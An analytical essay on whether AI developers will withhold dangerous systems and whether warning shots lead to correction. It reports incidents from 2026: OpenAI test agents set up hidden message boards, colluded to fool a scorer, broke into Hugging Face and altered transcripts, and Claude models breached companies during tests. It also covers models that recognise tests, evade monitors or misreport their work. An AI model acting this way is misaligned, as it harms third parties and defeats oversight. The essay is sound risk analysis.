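Competition could push even the larger company to release. Without a rival, it would hold the system back, because the expected loss of $20 billion is more than the $10 billion gain. But if a rival were about to release a similar system, waiting might cost the company $15 billion in lost customers. Releasing would lose it only $10 billion on average, so it would release. If the rival reasoned the same way, both companies would end up worse off than if a rule had kept both systems off the market.

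Withholding a dangerous system also protects a company less if its competitors release theirs. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to file a document called an S-1, which lists the risks to investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that one of these risks is that a serious incident with any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A careful company could therefore be harmed by an incident it did not cause.

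The same is true of an executive's fear for her own life. If her company and five others each create an independent 1% risk of killing everyone, she can reduce the total risk from about 5.9% to 4.9% by not releasing her company's system.

Carlsmith cites drug companies as a case of competition without a race to the bottom. In most countries, nobody can sell a new drug until a regulator has reviewed the trials, so a company that runs its trials properly doesn't lose the market to one that skips them. A similar rule that stopped both AI companies in the example from releasing their systems would leave each $10 billion better off on average than if both released.

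But drugs differ from AI systems in some important ways. A drug can't recognise that it is in a trial and behave better until the trial ends. Its worst effects also usually fall on the people who take it, which makes them easier to trace. And drug regulation became much stricter after disasters such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The drug industry is good evidence that rules can control a race, but not that companies would be this careful without them. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic largely relied on rules they had written themselves.

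### OpenAI restricts one model and shelves another

In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. "Critical" is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development until it had the safeguards the framework required.

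OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirms that Astra reached this level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke through a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The company at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it added a monitor that can stop unauthorised actions. It also trained the model to resist attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

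OpenAI accepted some delay and some inconvenience for legitimate customers, but it still sold GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI told customers Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

OpenAI had evidence that Astra was well behaved. The company gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own simulations and found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers. Both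 results could be right, since the tests were different, but they show how a company could judge a system safe when an outside tester would have serious doubts.

The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is better evidence that developers will withhold a dangerous system. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but announced in late September that it had shelved the model. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

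In tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. According to Mint, it had also become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there is a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment.

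Customers would notice these faults. Someone who delegates work to an agent needs to know what it did, so OpenAI's decision to wait fits the claim that unreliable systems don't sell. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that only seemed honest and obedient. Waiting also cost OpenAI less because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

After a wait of about seven weeks, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

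OpenAI's own safety results for the new model were mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, though OpenAI may have since reduced that fault a lot. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

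thezvi argues that similar scores actually mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That seems reasonable for a model that recognises more of them. None of this shows that GPT-6.2 would seek power. But it is a very useful model with acceptable test results that are getting harder to trust, which is the kind of release Carlsmith had in mind.

### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

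Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the news site Semafor reported that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The larger company in the example reasons similarly. If a rival is close behind, pausing loses customers and may not make anyone much safer.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But Anthropic's S-1 filing in October suggested that the company felt pressure to keep up. Anthropic told investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). NDTV Profit's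 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures and that its own judgements about what is safe to release could be wrong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic won't slow down by itself.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure. Taken literally, this is a stronger commitment than the February policy. But he didn't say how much confidence would be enough or who would check, and Anthropic had already dropped one promise of this kind.

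Anthropic's founders do at least have the power to hold back a dangerous system. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that they hold 50.1% of the vote and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders, whether to force a release or to make them be careful.

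A long delay would also be expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and almost $70 billion of this is due within a year. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares to the public, so it could probably afford to wait several months, but waiting several years would be much harder.

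### Who would pay for a disaster?

Courts could reduce the externality by making developers pay for the harm they cause. If the smaller company had to pay the full $10 trillion, its expected loss would be $100 billion and it wouldn't release the system. But it has only $200 billion, so liability beyond that amount wouldn't deter it any further. And if an AI system had permanently taken control of the world, there might be no courts left to make the company pay.

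Liability should work best for harm that a company can afford to pay for, such as damage from an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. If developers had to pay for such incidents, they would have a reason to fix problems that could also cause worse harm.

The law isn't yet clear even about these smaller cases. The victim could blame the company that trained the model, the business that built a product with it, or the user who gave it the task. According to *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Moran also mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. If it succeeds, developers could face costs even before a disaster happens, simply for taking the risk, which would be a much more useful deterrent.

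Insurance could in principle cover damages that a company could not pay itself. To cover the full $10 trillion at a 1% risk, an insurer would have to charge at least $100 billion, which is ten times what the release earns. A company required to buy this policy would bear the whole social cost of the risk in advance. The insurer would also have a strong reason to inspect the system.

Insurers may be unable to sell such a policy. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A policy covering the first $200 billion is more realistic, but a fair price would be about $2 billion, so the smaller company would still release the system.

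### More developers, and models anyone can copy

Once a few companies can build dangerous systems, more will probably learn how. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one releases such a system is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the first company to release a risky system may be the one that most underestimated the risk. He also worries that companies that spend less on safety could advance faster, so the least careful developers would have the most powerful systems. He acknowledges that this isn't inevitable, because more responsible developers may also have more talent and resources.

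Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, release open-weight models, meaning they publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. If a serious problem emerges later, the developer can't recall the copies. OpenAI limited Astra's hacking abilities to trusted testers, but a developer can't do this with an open-weight model, and users can run the model without any monitor.

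Open-weight developers cannot recall a model once they release it, which should make them more careful beforehand. But they may also feel less responsible for what happens afterwards, since other people run the model and may have retrained it. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model more closely and may find problems that its developer missed. This helps with weaker models, but it comes too late if the published model can already copy itself and resist correction.

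### Harm before release

A developer can decide not to release a system and still fail to contain it. Carlsmith calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence that nobody chose to give it. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that the risk of unauthorised actions applies during internal development. Its agents had broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test in July.

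A company may also use a system it won't sell. OpenAI's researchers already value their coding agents very highly, so the company could still be tempted to build its next model with one that wasn't safe enough for customers. That system could have access to the company's code and computers, and outsiders might not know it existed. OpenAI says its internal monitoring is similar to the monitoring it uses for Astra's customers. But customers can stop paying for a product they distrust, and they have no such influence over a system the company keeps for itself.

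## Will there be warning shots, and will people recognise them?

A developer who misjudges a system or fails to contain it may still get a second chance. If AI systems start seeking power while they are bad at it, people will see them fail and can fix the problem before stronger systems arrive. This only works if the failures come early and someone understands them.

### Why weak systems should fail first

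Weak systems are easier to stop and more likely to misbehave where someone will notice. As Carlsmith points out, it takes some strategic skill to predict which actions people will detect and correct.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would see systems fail in horrible, confusing ways, and presumably wouldn't keep building them. They would also have plenty of time to look for solutions. Garfinkel said there were no examples of such failures so far.

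The argument depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a serious incident happens every six months. Researchers will have about 20 incidents to learn from if systems take ten years to go from clumsy to very capable, but only two if that progress takes one year. Developers can also look for warnings by trying to provoke power-seeking in an environment they are confident they can control.

Ordinary mistakes don't count as warnings of this kind. Carlsmith doesn't think GPT-3 qualified when it gave people false information, for example. The most worrying behaviour is to act well in testing while planning to seek power after release. A system can't do that unless it understands itself, its overseers and the difference between testing and real use, so only a fairly sophisticated system could give this particular warning.

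By the time an AI system is capable of misbehaviour that would serve as a warning shot, it may also know to avoid giving one. Carlsmith suggests that understanding why power is useful may be closely related to understanding the consequences of getting caught. If a system learns both at about the same time, it might misbehave openly only very briefly, or never. This is a serious gap in Garfinkel's argument, because progress could be gradual overall but sudden in this one respect.

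### How warnings can stop while the problem remains

Suppose a system gets 100 chances to take computing power without permission. Its overseers would catch it on 90 of them and miss the other ten. The system makes an attempt whenever it predicts that they would miss it. The table shows what happens as its predictions improve while its goals and the overseers' methods stay the same.

| Share of chances the system judges correctly | Attempts the overseers catch | Attempts they miss |
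|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 99% | about 1 | about 10 |

Undetected misbehaviour has doubled, but the overseers see only the middle column, where misbehaviour has fallen by 98%. They might reasonably think that they had nearly solved the problem. Carlsmith adds that people could conclude that early systems misbehaved because they weren't intelligent enough, and that later systems no longer have this problem.

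Training can have the same effect. If developers penalise a system each time they catch it lying, it may learn not to lie, or only to avoid lies they would catch. The penalties also help it learn which lies those are.

Better monitoring still helps. If overseers would miss only one attempt in 100, even a system that could perfectly predict which attempts they would catch could get away with only one. But the number of attempts caught is a poor measure of how good the monitoring is, and it becomes less reliable as systems improve. A system with long-term goals could also behave well for years after release and misbehave only when conditions favoured it, for example because other AI systems had already caused chaos.

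### Systems that recognise tests

A system can also avoid giving warnings by recognising when people are testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported that training OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, had reduced the rate of these actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often identified the situation as a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

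A model's ability to recognise tests could distort their results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of its tests, it will misbehave in 5.5% of them. If a later version recognises 90%, the figure will fall to 1.9%, although the model misbehaves as often as before in real use.

Test awareness was still a problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, more than a year later. Researchers mostly measure it by reading a model's written reasoning, so they would miss a model that recognised a test without writing about it.

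### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent has to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, but intended to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

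Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from this group.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that shouldn't have been able to communicate found a way to do so. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes in a shared store of software packages, and other agents found the notes and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

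Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts (the records of what they did) and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them set out to fool it. One agent handed out assignments. When agents were running out of time, others recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chance of passing. Drexler had argued that collusion between AI services would be hard if developers kept them separate, but here the separation failed and the agents were very willing to cooperate.

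The agents were trying to fool a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test did not cover how an agent got its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. They were good at finding security flaws and organising a large group, but bad at predicting what their overseers would catch. This combination puts them nearer the top of the table than the bottom, which is somewhat reassuring.

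The agents turned to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for records that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. By the next day agents were inside the company's production systems, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of those systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

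The agents took more credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also used an account at another company to store files, and broke into a customer's application at a third company.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but most had already stopped, and METR doesn't know why. The eleven agents that seemed most important in coordinating the attack had all stopped by early on 12 July, many at the same moment. METR guesses that some outside process killed them. The attack was small enough to stop, but most of it was not stopped by anyone who understood what was happening.

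### Ten weeks of missed signs

The message board existed before July. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note in the same package store asking other agents for a file it needed. By 26 May, agents were using the store to reach the internet, and around that time a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board.

On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents that were using the store as a message board during an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the flaw and wiped the messages. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents set up a new board the next day.

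According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. Garfinkel's argument assumes that people who see a warning can recognise it and tell whoever has the power to act. In this case, staff seem to have noticed a series of security faults and fixed some of them without recognising that the agents themselves had become a problem.

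Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, when Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because its agents broke further into the company's own research systems on 19 July, which set off another alert. The next day, investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. This was nine days after agents had entered Hugging Face's systems and almost ten weeks after the first note.

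There had been even earlier signs in training. OpenAI later found in its records that cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems had both become more common during the training that produced the research model. In one task, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular time on it, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent gained full control of the machine and changed the time. It was rewarded for this, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI already had this evidence, but it was scattered among millions of runs.

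### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, all involving the test environment of Irregular, an outside company that helps evaluate its models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs, or about one in 23,500.

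Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they were supposed to break into a simulated target. They instead reached the real internet and gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations.

The earliest incident was in April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cyber tests that day, had identified all three incidents by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. So the earliest evidence was in Anthropic's files for about three months, and the company found it within two days of starting its review.

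All three models wrongly believed that they were still in a simulation. Researchers usually worry that a model could behave better when it thinks it is being tested than it would in real use. Here the belief made the models behave worse, because their assigned task in the test was to break in. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence of bad goals than the Hugging Face attack, but a model that can't tell a real company from an exercise is still dangerous because it may attack the company by mistake.

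The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own cyber testing, where agents took unsanctioned actions on live systems in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8%, a far higher share than Anthropic's, but the two figures don't show whose agents were worse. An agent can only misbehave on a live system if it can reach one, and a single fault in a test environment could affect many runs at once. METR also mentions that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

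Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two company disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. That was fair in July, but companies can only disclose incidents they have looked for, and Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's incident.

### Were the agents seeking power?

Hugging Face and METR disagreed about what the OpenAI agents were trying to do. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already sure their tasks had no solution to steal.

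METR used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. The tools classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in getting infrastructure or credentials. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

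That last group is the most relevant to power-seeking. These agents sought access partly because it might prove useful, which is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. This is better evidence than OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, because nobody designed ExploitGym to test whether agents would gather resources. But the agents were already taking a hacking test, so breaking into one more computer was a smaller step than it would be for an agent processing customs forms.

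Some would say that "rogue" is the wrong word here and that the fault lay in the test. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, removed safeguards and left a channel open between them. It had also trained its models to work together in other settings, and some of its training had rewarded cheating. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances. Defense One (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that agents can become over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they run with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get.

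This explains a lot about why the attack happened and points to things OpenAI can fix, but it is less convincing as a reason not to worry. Carlsmith expects trouble in situations that nobody planned for. Impossible tasks aren't rare outside laboratories either, since customers often ask for things that can't be done.

The agents also knew that they were going too far. METR read the transcripts and found that many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. This contradicts an earlier report in Fortune (2026), from late July, that the agents hadn't known they were hacking and may not have thought of it as cheating.

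A few agents held back. One refused to take part. Another, apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be manipulating a real person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them did.

One could also argue that the agents' motive hardly matters. Hugging Face lost the same data and credentials whether the agents were seeking power, solutions or a better score. If a company can't contain agents that are only trying to pass a test, it probably can't contain agents with worse aims. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, seems to have a similar concern when she warns that "Another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory".

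But an agent's motive affects what we should expect it to do next. An agent that wants a high score should lose interest in stolen credentials once it has the score, and better-designed tests would remove much of its reason to steal them. An agent with lasting goals would want to keep the access and would take more care to hide it from people. The OpenAI agents worked hard to evade automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs of them trying to evade human investigators.

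On balance, the attack was misaligned power-seeking in a limited sense. The agents gained access and control that nobody meant them to have because they were pursuing a score instead of the task OpenAI intended. Nearly everything METR describes served that narrow aim, so the attack was a precursor of the behaviour Carlsmith fears, not a small version of a takeover. It still counts as a warning shot. The Anthropic incidents are harder to classify because the models thought they were following instructions, and they are stronger evidence of unsafe testing than of power-seeking.

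### Relying on AI to read the evidence

METR's investigators couldn't read most of the evidence themselves because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts, and it produced well over a thousand pages.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking label, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

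The agents had also tampered with some of the records. They developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and at least 96 transcripts contain examples. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR, however, found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from those transcripts. All the tampering METR detected was small, obvious tests, but METR acknowledges that it could have missed more skilful examples.

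Defense One reports that investigators at Hugging Face tried to use OpenAI's tools to work out how the agents had got in, but OpenAI's safeguards against misuse blocked them. They used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

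## Do warnings lead to correction in time?

People can recognise a warning and still fail to solve the problem. Carlsmith thinks that warning shots should worry people a great deal, but that relying on them is too optimistic. Even if everyone knew that existing safeguards were inadequate, he expects some developers would carry on because they thought the risk was small or were willing to take it.

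### Five steps from a warning to a fix

Suppose an accounting agent reports that it has checked 500 invoices when it has opened only 300. Correcting this takes five steps:

1. Detect the behaviour. An auditor compares the agent's report with the record of files it opened.
2. Stop the system. The company switches off every copy, including any that the agent started itself.
3. Find the cause. Perhaps the training rewarded reports that looked complete, and nobody compared them with the record.
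4. Fix the cause and not only the symptom. The developer changes the training so that false reports no longer earn a reward.
5. Spread the fix. Other developers who trained their agents the same way change their training too.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong, as in Carlsmith's example of penalties that train a system to avoid only detectable lies. If the accounting agent tells 100 lies a month and auditors can detect 80, penalties might make it honest, or they might leave it telling the other 20. Either way, the auditors would find no lies. The developer could check by keeping one detection method out of training. If auditors still find lies with that method, the training has stopped the lies that were penalised without making the agent honest. But the check stops working if the agent learns what the method can detect.

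Correction can also fail at any of the other steps. If each step has an independent 90% chance of success, all five will succeed only 59% of the time. A second warning would raise the chance of at least one success to 83%, but only if the two attempts were independent. A company that misunderstood the first warning is probably more likely to misunderstand the second.

Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect that people can often stop a power-seeking system. The system might need at least as much computing power to improve itself as its developer used to train it. Manufacturing and scientific research can require a lot of equipment, which is hard to hide. The people trying to stop the system would probably also have better monitoring than people had in 2021, and AI tools of their own.

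### Why correction might be normal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect developers to correct AI systems much as engineers correct other technologies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations test a system on less important work before they trust it with important decisions. They give the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

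A deceptive system might pass these early tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to look for lies, and rely on protections outside the system, such as a bank's controls on large payments.

The historical evidence offered is mostly about how fixes become widely adopted. Companies in steamboat travel, mining and meatpacking once competed by cutting corners on safety, because much of the harm fell on other people. They stopped when regulation made them responsible for that harm. Regulators have also acted after a single alarming event. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, they introduced circuit breakers to limit such crashes.

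Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that correction doesn't always work. It is hard to prove that a social media feed caused a particular harm, and regulators have been slow to act. They also accept that a very powerful company could cause a catastrophe before its poor safety record put it out of business. Much of their confidence depends on their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, which the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes.

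In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had gradually given them more responsibility. This raises a different problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. They also expected agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI's agents were dangerous even though they were ineffective at passing their test.

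### Why AI failures might be harder to learn from

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, compares AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe. The cabin's pure oxygen and flammable materials made the fire worse. NASA later landed astronauts on the Moon in six of seven attempts.

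NASA could learn from the fire because its engineers understood each part of the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can examine an AI system's failure in this way, because developers train the system instead of designing its parts. When it misbehaves, they retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

They also expect people to learn the wrong lessons. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they needed to build more powerful AI quickly to defend against the next attack. People could get used to smaller incidents, because each escape attempt would be only slightly more competent than the last.

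Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as an example of a wasted warning. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but even the possibility seemed like a good reason to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research was still largely unrestricted, although the US government had become less willing to fund it.

This is a fair example of people failing to act under uncertainty. The Hugging Face attack was less ambiguous, since OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had carried it out. OpenAI also traced some of the agents' behaviour to training tasks that had rewarded cheating. Nobody explained what had happened inside the model, but OpenAI had still found something specific to fix, rather than simply retraining the model and hoping the behaviour would stop.

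In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) points out that history also contains many failed predictions of catastrophe, including those about the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. He adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

Y2K may be better evidence that people act on warnings than that they ignore them. Programmers spent years fixing old software before the year 2000, which probably prevented some of the predicted failures. But they knew what was causing the problem and when it would happen, while AI developers know neither with much confidence.

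Warning shots might stop people from building a superintelligence without making one any safer to build. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore be right about the danger but too pessimistic about whether people would avoid it. A LessWrong commenter, dvd, thinks warning shots bear on both questions. If an AI system only slightly weaker than humanity never showed signs of meaning people harm, it might mean none, which would be mildly reassuring about its successors, or it might be hiding its intentions.

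### Nuclear power and climate change

Nuclear power is one of the more encouraging precedents for correction. Narayanan and Kapoor note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but had no equivalent race over nuclear power. The effects of an accident at a power station are mostly local, and public opposition greatly limited the industry in many countries.

Germany passed a law to close all its nuclear reactors less than four months after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It had passed a phase-out law in 2002, so its politicians had already debated the idea and worked out how to do it.

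Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors shows that people can stop using a valuable technology after a warning. It provides less evidence that they can find and fix the cause of a problem, because Germany closed the reactors instead of making them safer. A reactor also takes years to build and stays in one place, whereas someone can copy an AI model to another country in hours. Germany could get electricity from other sources, but a company that gave up its best AI agents might have nothing comparable to use.

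Climate change is a less encouraging comparison. Carlsmith notes that a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The issue began to reach high levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Scientists had found the problem and its cause, but people failed to fix it, partly because many countries and companies contribute to it and other people bear most of the harm.

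Carlsmith thinks the comparison with climate change is sobering but imperfect, because harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to a particular company. Only a few companies train the most capable models, which should also make them easier to regulate than everyone who burns fuel. But people have had decades to respond to climate change, whose cause they understand, and they may not have that long with AI.

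People may react to a power-seeking AI system as quickly as Germany did if its failures are obvious and its developer can switch it off. If the system is profitable and its failures are hard to interpret, the response may be more like climate policy.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after the July incidents. Kate O'Flaherty (2026) reports for the International Bar Association that Anthropic paused training in late July. Anthropic also built a monitor that automatically blocks actions that look like attempts to escape or exploit a test environment. In its own August post, Anthropic describes a limited pause, in which it stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

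On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The journalist Alex Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on 20 September, 23 days after that run began. OpenAI contained the incident and paused the training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days.

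OpenAI used the second pause to test its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these problems, restricted internet access, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

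OpenAI's response was a serious attempt at correction. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that a developer should test its new controls against a similar challenge, because restarting without trouble doesn't show that it has solved the problem. OpenAI did something close to this and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more capable or more persistent agent might still find a difficult route.

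OpenAI also decided for itself when training was safe enough to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier pilot review. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

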